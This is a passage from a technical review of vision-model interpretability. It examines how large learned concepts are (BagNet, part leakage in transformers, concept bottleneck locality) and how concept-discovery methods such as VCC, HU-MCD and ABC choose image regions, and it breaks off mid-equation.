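The smaller patches were enough to match AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. Each larger patch covers about as much of the image as one cell of a 7 by 7 grid.

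Some of the small patterns were outside the object. BagNet often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up. It recognised flamingos by their beaks and confused them with storks.

BagNet's maps of class evidence can cover a large part of an object, but each map is made up of small detections, because each position uses only the pixels in its own square. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score in the 33-pixel model with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 if it didn't. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original, so the model could classify images almost as well by counting the patches above the threshold as by using their exact scores.

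This shows that a network can classify many photographs without large concepts, but ordinary networks might still use them. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together. In BagNet, the effects of masking well-separated patches add up exactly. For example, if masking one wheel lowers the score by 2 and masking the other lowers it by 1, masking both lowers it by 3. If masking both lowered it by 5, the network would be combining information from the two wheels.

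VGG-16, an older convolutional network, had few such interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Scrambling images into textures with similar local features lowered its accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions, and the scrambling technique doesn't work on ResNets and DenseNets. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured concept sizes in a ResNet, a DenseNet and a vision transformer, so the evidence from VGG-16 may not apply to those models.

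Later researchers have used BagNet mainly to control which pixels a concept can depend on. *This actually looks like that* (2024) combines BagNet with the prototypes of ProtoPNet, so that each prototype depends on a small region of fixed size. In such a network, an attribution map wider than one receptive field must come from several detections.

### Information from distant parts

In most other networks, a position can store information about distant parts of the image. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this happens within a single object. Metonymy means referring to something by one of its parts or by something associated with it, such as "the crown" for a monarchy. In a vision model, the vectors over a bird's wing might contain information about the whole bird.

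Aniraj and colleagues divided birds and faces into parts and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes from the vectors of one part at a time. They then compared how well the correct part (the head, for bill colour) and the wrong parts predict an attribute. Part specificity is the difference between the two results, measured in mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. If the wing predicts bill colour as well as the head does, part specificity is zero.

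A low value doesn't prove that information has moved between positions, because a bird's wing may reveal its species and therefore the usual colour of its bill. Aniraj and colleagues controlled for this by computing the vectors in two ways. With late masking, they average the vectors that lie over the part after the transformer has processed the whole image. With early masking, attention can't pass between parts, so the vectors can only contain information from the part. Natural correlations affect both versions, but information can leak between parts only with late masking.

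| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking raised part specificity in all seven models that Aniraj and colleagues tested with and without it. They describe the increase as around threefold for birds and tenfold for faces. Threefold is generous, since the individual ratios range from about 1.2 to 3.7 for birds, compared with about 4 to 15 for faces. They suggest that early masking helps less with birds because the attributes of birds are more strongly correlated.

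They also tested chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the visible signs of disease. With RAD-DINO, a model built for such images, the part that best predicted a finding overlapped the outline in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking.

Leakage also affected the size of learned parts. Aniraj and colleagues trained a model in two stages, where the first stage proposes parts and the second processes each part in isolation. The proposed parts were larger than those from a model with only the first stage. A small region is enough if its vectors contain information about the surroundings, but without leakage the region has to include all the pixels needed to predict the attribute. On birds, the agreement between the learned and the annotated parts rose from 50.3 to 73.9 on an index where 100 is perfect.

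A linear classifier can show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a more direct test on a vision transformer trained to count objects. The researchers took the middle-layer vector over an object in an image with two objects and copied it to the corresponding position in an image with one object. The prediction rose from 1 to 2, even though there was already an object at that position. The vector over one object therefore carried information about the whole image, and the model used it. Counting may encourage models to store whole-image information in such vectors more than ordinary classification does.

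If a position depends on distant parts, a faithful attribution map should include them. A concept active only over a bird's bill could therefore have a correct map that covers the whole bird.

### Bird attributes predicted from the wrong part

Two studies of concept bottleneck models tested whether the models predict named concepts from the parts those concepts describe. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to fully predict the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect its prediction of the concept.

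In their test on photographs, Raman and colleagues compared the effect of masking the part that a concept describes with the effect of masking an unrelated part. On the CUB dataset of 200 bird species, the concept's predicted probability changed by an average of 0.113 when the correct part was hidden and 0.107 when an unrelated part was hidden. In one example, the model's prediction of tail colour stayed the same after a black mask hid the tail. The difference was larger on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes where the concepts were whole objects such as bowls (0.144 against 0.095). The main results use black masks, which are unnatural, but they confirmed the results with masks of average colour.

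They also trained small networks on artificial images in which each location holds a triangle or a square, independently of the others, so a network gains nothing by using one shape to predict another. Yet specially chosen changes outside a shape's region could shift its predicted probability by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Deeper networks remained vulnerable when the researchers kept the receptive field the same size, so a large receptive field was not the only cause. But these changes were designed to mislead the network, and they don't show which pixels it uses in an ordinary image.

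Real datasets add a second cause, because their concepts are correlated. Raman and colleagues derived how well a model can predict one concept from others without looking at it. Suppose that each of $s$ known concepts has a value that occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and that this value predicts the unknown concept with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. The overall error is then at most

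$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s .$$

With $\alpha=0.02$, $\beta=0.5$ and six known concepts, this comes to less than 4%. The second term is the probability that none of the six values occurs, assuming independence. A model could therefore learn to predict tail colour accurately from the head, wings and breast. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the predictions more stable.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, limited the receptive field directly. They trained models to predict 112 bird concepts, using either a ResNet-50 or a BagNet, and then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the concept scores alone:

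| Network | What one position can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

For comparison, classifiers that received each image's human annotations instead of the model's concept scores identified at most 37.5% of the birds correctly. The annotations are noisy, so this isn't a strict limit. But the ResNet's scores evidently contain a lot of species information that the named concepts don't express, and most of it disappears when each score can depend only on a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues caution that replacing the network may change more than the receptive field.

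The fall in concept accuracy from 95.8% to 90.4% does not prove that many concepts need a wide area. Saralajew and colleagues explain the fall by noting that very small patches can miss shapes and patterns, but part of it may reflect worse recognition of species. The models learned from labels that are the same for every image of a species, and these labels agree with what annotators saw in the individual images only about 82% of the time. A model can get well above that level only by recognising the species and predicting its typical attributes.

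Small receptive fields also didn't ensure that the model used the right body part. In BagNet-33, the researchers could trace each concept score to a single small patch. This patch lay close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often predicted the colour of the body, wing or tail from the head, which is very characteristic of the species. When the researchers trained it on the annotations of individual images instead, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

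Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the part that each concept describes. In BagNet-33, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered their concepts' scores by only 0.135. They also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector as well as a score. In that model, blurring the part a concept describes lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The class prediction therefore depended on the blurred part much more than one would infer from the concept scores.

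So even an accurate map for a concept such as "red wing" may include the head, just as the evidence for a dog's eye may include the snout.

### How the attribution method changes the size

For most networks, attribution maps are approximations, and the choice of approximation can change the pixel count a great deal.

Maps enlarged from the feature grid make small concepts look bigger. If one position in the middle of a 7 by 7 grid detects the 16-pixel shirt button from the earlier example, the sizes are:

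| Map of the button | Spatial size |
|---|---|
| Even attribution over the button itself | 205 pixels |
| Even attribution over the grid cell | 820 pixels |
| Smooth (bilinear) enlargement of the grid | About 1,800 pixels |

Smooth enlargement spreads the value of one cell over 64 by 64 pixels, though the outer part is faint. A concept that evenly fills half the image has a size of about 20,000 pixels, and enlargement barely changes this. This concept is about 98 times the size of the button in the first map but only 11 times its size in the last. Enlargement therefore makes concepts look more similar in size than they are. FaCT avoids this problem because it traces concepts to individual pixels.

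Noise, by contrast, makes concepts look larger than they are. Raw gradient maps can contain many weak values scattered over the image. Suppose a concept depends on 400 pixels with an attribution of 1 each. Its size is 320, because 320 pixels cover 80% of the positive attribution. Suppose noise then adds 0.01 to half of the other pixels and −0.01 to the rest. The noise at each pixel is only 1% as strong as the signal, but the positive half adds up to about 249. Covering 80% of the positive attribution now takes about 12,300 pixels.

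The 80% cut-off matters too, and changing it can reverse the order of two concepts. In this example, 100 pixels hold 79% of concept A's attribution and another 10,000 share the remaining 21%, while concept B's attribution is spread evenly over 1,000 pixels:

| Cut-off | Size of A | Size of B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95 | 750 |
| 80% | 577 | 800 |
| 90% | 5,339 | 900 |

Concept A is either much smaller or much larger than concept B, depending on how much weak attribution we count. Reporting sizes at several cut-offs would show whether such reversals are common.

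A map may also not reflect what the network learned. One sanity check replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the original can't be showing what the network learned. It may instead be showing the edges in the photograph, and its area would then measure the photograph rather than the concept. Adebayo and colleagues published checks of this kind in 2018, and Raman and colleagues cite their work as a demonstration that attribution maps are fragile.

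Brendel and Bethge's masking experiment gives an idea of how much the methods differ. For each method, they masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with the highest attribution, about 13% of the image, and measured how much probability the network still gave to its leading class. A lower number means that the method found more important pixels:

| Source of the map | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|
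| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0.515 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.379 | 0.423 |
| BagNet with 17-pixel patches | 0.263 | 0.326 |

The BagNet maps did better than the first three methods, even though they came from a different network and those methods had access to the network being explained. The experiment tested maps for classes rather than concepts, and masking can disturb a network in other ways. Still, a pixel count based on plain gradients would have missed many of the pixels that mattered.

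### What exact sums repair

FaCT's pixel contributions add up exactly, so its maps can't include contributions that the network never computed. However, the maps can still include many weak contributions, and the measured size depends on the cut-off.

The sizes also apply only to B-cos networks. Their training favours weights that align with the input, so they may learn larger or smaller concepts than ordinary networks do. Measuring an ordinary network with an approximate method wouldn't show whether they do, because a difference in size could come from either the network or the method.

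An exact sum also doesn't show which pixels are necessary, because the linear map behind it changes as soon as a pixel changes. The B-cos units from the previous section, with $B=2$ and the inputs 3 and 4, illustrate how much this can matter:

| Weights | Output | Contributions of the two inputs | Output after the second input becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1.8 and 3.2 | 1.08 |
| (1, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 and 0 | 3 |

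In the first row, removing the second input lowers the output by 3.92, although its contribution was 3.2. The output falls further because the remaining input no longer points in the direction of the weights, so its contribution shrinks too. In the second row, the second input contributes nothing, yet removing it raises the output from 1.8 to 3. A map of contributions would leave this input blank even though the output depends on it.

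In a whole network, a pixel could also contribute a lot to a concept without being necessary for it. If a concept is active whenever either of a dog's eyes is visible, the map may divide the credit between both eyes. Spatial size would then include both eyes, even though hiding one would barely change the concept's activation.

### Showing the network part of the region

The most direct way to separate many small detections from one wide detection is to hide part of the concept region and see whether the concept is still active. The two explanations predict different results:

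| What the network receives | Many small detections | One wide detection |
|---|---|---|
| A small window around one active position | The concept stays active there | The concept becomes weak or inactive |
| Half of the region | The summed activation falls by about half | It falls much further if both halves are needed |
| The whole region cut up and rearranged | The activation changes little | The activation falls |

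Researchers would need to record the activation at individual positions as well as the sum, because hiding half of a dog's fur lowers the sum even if the activation is unchanged wherever fur is still visible.

The fill used for the hidden area could distort the result, because its edge may activate concepts of its own, as the grey background in ACE might. B-cos networks have no neutral fill colour, because even black pixels can contribute to an activation. FaCT also keeps only the strongest concepts at each position, so "fur" could disappear because another concept became slightly stronger. Measuring concept strengths before this selection and repeating the test with several fills would reduce these problems.

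The closest experiments are insertion tests like that of Han and colleagues, who restored an image patch by patch and tracked how a concept's activation recovered. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) uses the same kind of test with effective receptive fields computed separately for each concept and image. Of the attribution methods it compares, AttnLRP led to the fastest recovery. Both studies average the area under the recovery curve over many images and concepts to find out which method ranks patches best. The average doesn't show whether a particular concept recovers gradually, as more tufts of fur appear, or suddenly, once the last necessary piece of a shoreline is in place.

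The other experiments each cover part of the test. Brendel and Bethge checked whether distant patches interact, but they measured the effect on class scores, not on concepts. Raman and colleagues and Saralajew and colleagues hid parts of birds, but they studied concepts that people had named in advance. None of these studies selected learned concepts with large attribution maps and tested whether a small piece of the region was enough to activate them. It is unclear whether anyone else has.

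## How can concepts be found from regions of different sizes?

To find concepts of different sizes, a method needs image pieces of different sizes and a way to set their boundaries. ACE uses pixel colours, and PCMNet uses learned part masks. Other methods use the activations of the network being explained, a separate segmentation model, or a map of where the network responds most strongly.

### Segmenting the network's own features

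Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis saw a weakness in both ACE and CRAFT, which divide images into pieces whose boundaries are unrelated to the features that define the concepts. In response, they designed *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, which draws the boundaries with the same activations that it later analyses.

VCC takes 50 images of one class and a set of layers that the user selects. It then divides each image from the top layer down:

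1. At the highest selected layer, it groups the positions of the feature grid by the similarity of their activation vectors. Each group is a segment.
2. At the next layer down, it takes one segment at a time and groups the positions inside it into smaller segments.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the lowest selected layer.

The number of segments isn't fixed in advance. VCC sets it with the silhouette method, which scores each position by how well it fits its group. If $a$ is the position's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

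$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

A position with $a=1$ and $b=4$ scores 0.75, and one halfway between two groups scores 0. The method tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number with the highest average score, so a crowded street can get more segments than an empty sky.

To turn segments into concepts, VCC takes each segment, sets the rest of the photograph to zero and passes the result through the network again. This prevents the surroundings from influencing the activations, but it uses the same blank fill that Fel and colleagues criticised in ACE. VCC then averages the activations over the grid, sorts the segments of each layer into 25 clusters and discards clusters whose segments come from too few images.

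Kowal and colleagues measured the average size of the segments as a share of the image:

| Layer | ACE on ResNet-50 | VCC on ResNet-50 | VCC on VGG-16 | VCC on MViT | VCC on ViT-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (lowest) | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Second | 2.0% | 11.9% | 6.8% | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Third | 1.9% | 23.9% | 15.5% | 28.1% | 35.8% |
| Fourth (highest) | 2.1% | 47.9% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.1% |

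MViT and ViT-b are vision transformers. ACE's segments stayed between 1.0% and 2.8% of the image in all four networks because of its settings. It divides each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives 145 segments that together cover the image three times and average 2.1% of it.

VCC's segments grow more than tenfold from the lowest to the highest layer of ResNet-50. Kowal and colleagues present this growth as a check on their method, because receptive fields also grow with depth and segments should grow with them. They acknowledge that the result is "expected by design".

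The design may account for nearly all of the growth. Every segment in a lower layer lies inside a segment from the layer above, so segments can only get smaller on the way down. The silhouette method needs at least two groups, so each step cuts a segment into two or more pieces. If every segment were cut into exactly two, the average sizes from the top layer down would be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.3%. The measured values for ResNet-50 are 47.9%, 23.9%, 11.9% and 4.2%.

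The transformer results make it harder to attribute the growth in segment size to the receptive field. The paper's table lists the whole image as the receptive field for all four layers of both transformers, yet their segments grow about as steeply as those of ResNet-50. For ViT-b, Kowal and colleagues also plotted segment size against the average distance over which attention gathers information, and this distance may increase with depth. But the segmentation procedure would also produce growing segments in a network with random weights. Segmenting each layer independently would remove the growth caused by the procedure and show whether any remains.

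How much the segments shrink between layers depends on the network. From the fourth layer to the third, the average segment shrinks by a factor of two in ResNet-50 and three in VGG-16, which implies that the silhouette method found more divisions in VGG-16's activations.

VCC's segments differ greatly in size between layers, and they can also differ within a layer. In an example for ViT-b, the last layer contained concepts for both small patches and entire images. This does not support the claim by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues that VCC assumes a fixed size for every concept. A narrower but fair criticism is that the order in which VCC cuts the image largely determines the typical segment size at each layer, so the average sizes are weak evidence of how large the network's concepts are.

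The number of concepts, by contrast, falls with depth. For an average class, VCC found 10.4 concepts in the first block of ResNet-50, then 8.0, 5.1 and 3.0 in the later blocks. For the same architecture trained on images and captions as part of CLIP, the counts were 11.1, 7.5, 5.7 and 2.4. Kowal and colleagues attribute the decline to early layers containing many colours and textures that classes share, while the last layer mostly separates the foreground from the background.

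Cutting each image into about two segments at the top layer makes such a pair of concepts likely from the start. Fifty images give only about 100 segments there, compared with around 1,200 at the first layer. But the procedure doesn't fully explain the counts. When Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer of three networks, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, between 30% and 40% of the way through the network. If the number of concepts simply followed the number of segments, it would peak at the first layer.

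VCC can also show how larger concepts depend on smaller ones. It tests whether a slight change along the direction of a concept in an earlier layer would bring the activations of a later-layer concept's segments closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the connection is the share of segments whose activations would move closer. In VGG-16, a concept for a wheel on the road drew on separate concepts for wheels and for asphalt. This is one way to represent an arrangement that no single small region contains, although the larger segment still has to come from the top-down cuts. Analysing four layers takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, while analysing all layers takes 36 hours.

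### Using another model's segments

A segmentation model outlines the objects in an image. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, can do this for many kinds of images without further training. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used SAM instead of colour-based segments, or superpixels, because "a proper superpixel size is often hard to decide". Large segments are easier to understand but less precise than small ones. With SAM, the size of a segment depends on the object it outlines.

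Explain Any Concept works on a single image. It treats SAM's segments as players in a game and computes each one's Shapley value, which is the average change in the network's output when the segment joins a set of visible segments. Suppose that a photograph has only two segments, a dog's head and its body. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 if only the head is visible, 0.2 if only the body is visible, 0.9 with both and 0 with neither:

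| Segment | Change when it comes first | Change when it comes second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Body | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.9, the probability when both segments are visible. Twenty segments have more than a million combinations, so Sun and colleagues test a sample of them. They also replace most of the network with a small model that receives a list of visible segments instead of an image. This model learns to imitate the network on one photograph and reuses the network's final layer.

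Sun and colleagues report that their method identified important regions more accurately than popular methods based on pixels or superpixels. However, it calls a region of one photograph a concept without checking whether that region resembles anything in other images. A list of important segments also doesn't show what the network used inside each one, such as the shape of the dog's head or the colour of its fur.

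*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) uses SAM to find recurring patterns. Its method, HU-MCD, extends *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) by clustering the activation vectors of whole segments instead of individual grid positions.

HU-MCD begins with 400 images of a class. For each image, it takes the finest division that SAM provides and keeps only the segments that cover at least 1% of the image's area. In a 224 by 224 image, 1% is 502 pixels, so the 400-pixel dog's eye from the earlier example and the 16-pixel shirt button would both be too small. The method therefore lets regions vary in size but excludes some of the small concepts that prompted the objection to fixed patches.

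HU-MCD computes activations for an irregular segment at its original size and proportions, without surrounding it with grey. To do this, it passes a mask through the network along with the image and, after each layer, discards activations that depend only on hidden pixels.

An existing solution handles the edges of the mask by padding the segment with averages of nearby visible pixels, but this could erase the shape of a small car tyre. Grobrügge and colleagues instead apply the mask only after the first convolution. In ResNet-50, that layer has a 7 by 7 window, so the network can use a narrow band of real pixels around the segment. They slightly shrink any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image, because a band around the background would otherwise reveal the object's outline.

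The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* compares this masking with two simpler options: grey fill at the segment's original scale, and grey fill after cropping and enlarging the segment, as ACE does. It tracks the network's accuracy as concepts are removed or restored in order of importance. Masking produced the most faithful order, while the two grey versions performed about equally well. This is more direct evidence against grey fill than the comparison between ACE and CRAFT, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

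The supplement's other conclusion, that scale and proportions matter, is less certain. Grey fill at the original scale preserves both but exposes the network to more grey. Enlarging reduces the grey but distorts the segment. The similar results suggest that the two kinds of damage are about equal, but they could also mean that neither matters much. Masking a segment after enlarging it would help to separate the effects of fill and scale.

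HU-MCD sorts the segments into clusters. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per image of the class, which gave 11 to 20 clusters for the ten ImageNet classes tested. HU-MCD then finds the main directions in which each cluster's activations vary. A concept in HU-MCD is therefore a subspace spanned by several directions, whereas CRAFT and ICE use one direction per concept.

Every activation vector $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ can then be written as a sum of one part $\boldsymbol{\phi}_l$ for each concept and a remainder $\boldsymbol{\phi}_\perp$ that no concept covers. If $\mathbf{w}$ contains the final layer's weights for a class, the class score (apart from any constant term) splits in the same way:

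$$\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\boldsymbol{\phi}=\sum_l \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\boldsymbol{\phi}_l+\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\boldsymbol{\phi}_\perp .$$

If "wheel" contributes 4, "window" 2 and the remainder 1, the score is 7. Decomposing the weights in a similar way gives a completeness score for the class, which indicates how much of the classifier the concepts account for. The completeness score ranged from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans.

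Completeness shows users how much the concepts leave out, a warning that ACE doesn't provide. But a high value doesn't mean the regions were well chosen, because subspaces with enough directions would cover all of the weights even if the segments behind them were random. Completeness was lowest for the class with the fewest clusters and highest for the class with the most, although the relationship was not exact for the classes in between.

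Grobrügge and colleagues also tested the concepts on 41 people. Participants saw a highlighted region in one image and matched it to one of five groups of example regions:

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognizable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognizable concepts with a distinct description | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

The comparison with MCD is more informative because both methods cluster activations into subspaces. Participants could often recognize an individual MCD concept but struggled to tell it from the others. SAM's segments also have clean outlines, while MCD's regions are blocks enlarged from the grid, so part of the advantage may come from clearer pictures. ACE's segments already varied in size, so its lower score can't be due to fixed patches.

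HU-MCD also did better than ACE and MCD when Grobrügge and colleagues deleted concepts from 500 images or inserted them into blank ones, though at some points it only equalled MCD. ACE was close to random in the insertion test. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, so HU-MCD couldn't score better just by removing larger areas.

Segments can also be part of the classifier. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a network that receives an image as a set of SAM segments and records the relative area of each. It scores the segments for named concepts, converts these scores into evidence for each class and combines the evidence with learned weights. Users can see how much each segment contributed. The choice of regions affects the prediction as well as the explanation, so the classifier may miss an object that SAM misses.

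*SAM 3* (2025), a newer segmentation model, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example image or both, and outlines every matching object in a photograph. Its training data contains 4 million distinct concept labels. The model would make it easy to collect regions of many sizes for a named concept, but a person would choose the name and SAM 3 would draw the outline, so neither would depend on the network being explained.

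### Cutting where the network responds

Segmentation produces regions for the whole image, including parts that the network may ignore. Attribution maps offer a way to concentrate on the parts that matter. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, used Grad-CAM for this:

1. They compute a heatmap for the predicted class.
2. They place square windows at random, add up the heatmap values inside each one and keep the window with the highest total.
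3. They set that area of the heatmap to zero and repeat the search to find further patches.
4. They black out the selected patches in the image and stop adding patches when the next one changes the class score by less than 0.1.

All the windows have the same side length, so this method varies the location and number of patches but not their size. An eye would get one patch and a large area of fur might get several. The later steps describe each patch separately, so the method doesn't record that the patches over the fur belong together. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' criticism of fixed sizes therefore applies more clearly to this method than to VCC.

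Meynen and colleagues also avoid resizing, but in a different way from HU-MCD. They pass the full image through the network once and cut each patch's window out of the activations, which can therefore reflect parts of the image outside the patch. For each patch, they list the filters with the strongest responses. A filter here is one entry in the activation vector, taken across the whole grid. They then search for filters that often appear together in these lists and predict a class. In one example, filters 92, 274 and 288 together indicate a Siberian husky.

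The researchers tested the selected filters by switching them off and measuring the accuracy for each class:

| | Filters switched off in VGG-16 | Accuracy of VGG-16 | Filters switched off in ResNet-50 | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.6% | 0 | 76.1% |
| Random filters | 10.0 | 71.4% | 10.0 | 76.1% |
| Earlier method | 5.4 | 50.5% | 5.4 | 69.7% |
| Best version of the patch method | 10.2 | 45.7% | 10.2 | 68.6% |

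The patch method clearly finds filters that matter. It lowered accuracy slightly more than the earlier method, but it switched off almost twice as many filters. A version that removed 6.8 filters left VGG-16 at 55.2% accuracy, so the earlier method lowered accuracy more with fewer filters. The test also didn't include randomly placed patches, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM chose better places to cut.

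Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026) let region size vary in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*. They argue that colour-based segments and random crops are chosen without regard to which parts of the image the model responds to, so they can split one of the model's concepts into pieces or produce concepts it doesn't use. Their method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), starts from feature maps, each of which records one filter's response at every grid position.

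For each image, ABC groups similar feature maps and averages each group, leaving three to eight maps. It divides each averaged map into segments at three resolutions and chooses one segment that contains much of the strongest activity and little else. It then draws a rectangle around this segment and crops the image to it. The rectangles can have any size and proportions, and those from different maps can overlap. A head and the eye within it could therefore both become patches, which isn't possible when every position belongs to only one part.

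However, ABC makes the region sizes more similar by defining strong activity as the top 5% of each averaged map, or about 2,500 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. This area is the same whether the filters respond to a small spot or to a meadow that fills half the picture. It therefore includes weaker responses around the spot but leaves out most of the meadow. The final rectangles still vary in size because the active pixels can be compact or scattered and the segments come in three resolutions. Bianchi and colleagues don't report how much the sizes varied.

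ABC passes the patches through the network without resizing them. This works because convolutions can process an image of any size, and the average over the grid always has the same number of entries. But convolutional networks usually add zeros around the edges of their input, and in a small patch these zeros can affect every grid position. ABC therefore avoids ACE's grey border, but artificial edges can still influence the result.

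Keeping the original scale can also split a concept by size. For the class "traffic light", ABC found two concepts that showed the bodies of traffic lights at different levels of zoom, and rated them the most similar pair for that class. The network may distinguish near from distant traffic lights, or the patches may differ only because the smaller ones contain less detail. ACE reduces this problem by enlarging its segments, but this loses information about scale that the network might use.

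ABC then applies NMF, as CRAFT does, but chooses the number of directions automatically. It tries between 7 and 20 directions and keeps the number that makes the patches within each concept most similar. It also discards incoherent concepts and merges close duplicates, which left 4 to 12 concepts per class.

In a matching game with 216 valid participants, people chose the right group out of three for 94.9% of ABC's concepts and 69.3% of CRAFT's. But the cleaning steps alone would make ABC's groups easier to distinguish, and Bianchi and colleagues note that CRAFT's default of ten concepts produced overlapping ones. Applying the same cleaning to CRAFT would show how much the flexible rectangles contributed.

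ABC and CRAFT performed similarly in a test that deleted concepts from 5,000 images. Deleting the most important concept lowered the class score more with ABC than with CRAFT, but the rest of their deletion curves looked much alike. For every concept, the test hid only the part of its map above the 95th percentile, so it removed about the same area for large and small concepts. It therefore couldn't reveal a benefit from matching a concept's true extent.

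### What each source of boundaries brings with it

None of these sources is neutral, and each can make a concept appear larger or smaller than it is:

| Method | Source of the boundaries | Do regions vary in size? | Main limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCC | The network's activations | Yes, especially between layers | Each layer subdivides the segments above it |
| Explain Any Concept | SAM | Yes | The objects that SAM outlines |
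| HU-MCD | SAM | Yes | At least 1% of the image |
| Meynen and colleagues | Grad-CAM | No, only in place and number | One window size for all patches |
| ABC | Groups of feature maps | Yes | The top 5% of each map guides the cut |

VCC follows the network's own features most closely, but the network's grid limits how precise its boundaries can be. At the last layer of ResNet-50, a boundary can't follow anything much finer than a 32-pixel cell. The vector in a cell may also contain information about distant parts of an object, as Aniraj and colleagues found for birds and faces. VCC could then group two positions because their vectors contain similar information, even though the pixels there show different things. Passing the segments through the network again removes the outside information from the concept's activations, but it doesn't change the boundary.

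SAM draws much finer boundaries, but it learned them from regions that people outlined. This probably helped HU-MCD in its user study, since people more easily recognize the kinds of objects that people choose to outline. It is a disadvantage when a network combines things that people would separate. For example, BagNet associated fingers and a greenish background with a tench, and SAM would probably place these in different segments. HU-MCD can still reveal a misleading cue if the cue is a separate object, such as the human hands it found as a concept for the tailed frog.

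A single outline can also contain several concepts. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts for textures, emotions and actions as well as objects. The outline of a smiling face fits "face", "smile" and "skin" equally well, but HU-MCD assigns each segment only to the concept most active in it. SAM's errors matter more in unfamiliar images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) repeats a warning that Explain Any Concept could explain a medical image with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

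Methods that crop regions where the network responds don't rely on another model to define objects, but they can miss regions. If Grad-CAM gives a low value to a region the network depends on, Meynen and colleagues' method won't place a patch there, and no later step can recover it. VCC and HU-MCD cover most of the image first and estimate importance afterwards, so an error in estimating importance changes a concept's rank but doesn't remove the concept.

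ABC has a different weakness, which is that a network can respond strongly to a region without using it to choose the class. The activation may also be in a different place from the evidence that caused it, as with the "elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2. ABC doesn't yet work on transformers such as DINOv2, but a convolutional network with wide receptive fields could have the same problem. A rectangle around the activation would then have the wrong content, whatever its size.

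## What changes in an explanation when the size of concepts changes?

CRAFT, VCC, HU-MCD and ABC differ in how they cut images into regions, group activations and rank concepts, so comparing them can't show what size alone does to an explanation. That requires changing only the size of the image pieces within a single method, which few researchers have done.

### Changing only the patch size

The most direct test comes from Bhusal and colleagues. Their method, FACE (not to be confused with FaCT), analyses 64-pixel crops in the same way as CRAFT but also tries to preserve the network's predictions:

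$$\min_{\mathbf{U}\ge 0,\ \mathbf{W}\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{A}-\mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(h(\mathbf{A})\,\Vert\,h(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf T})\bigr).$$

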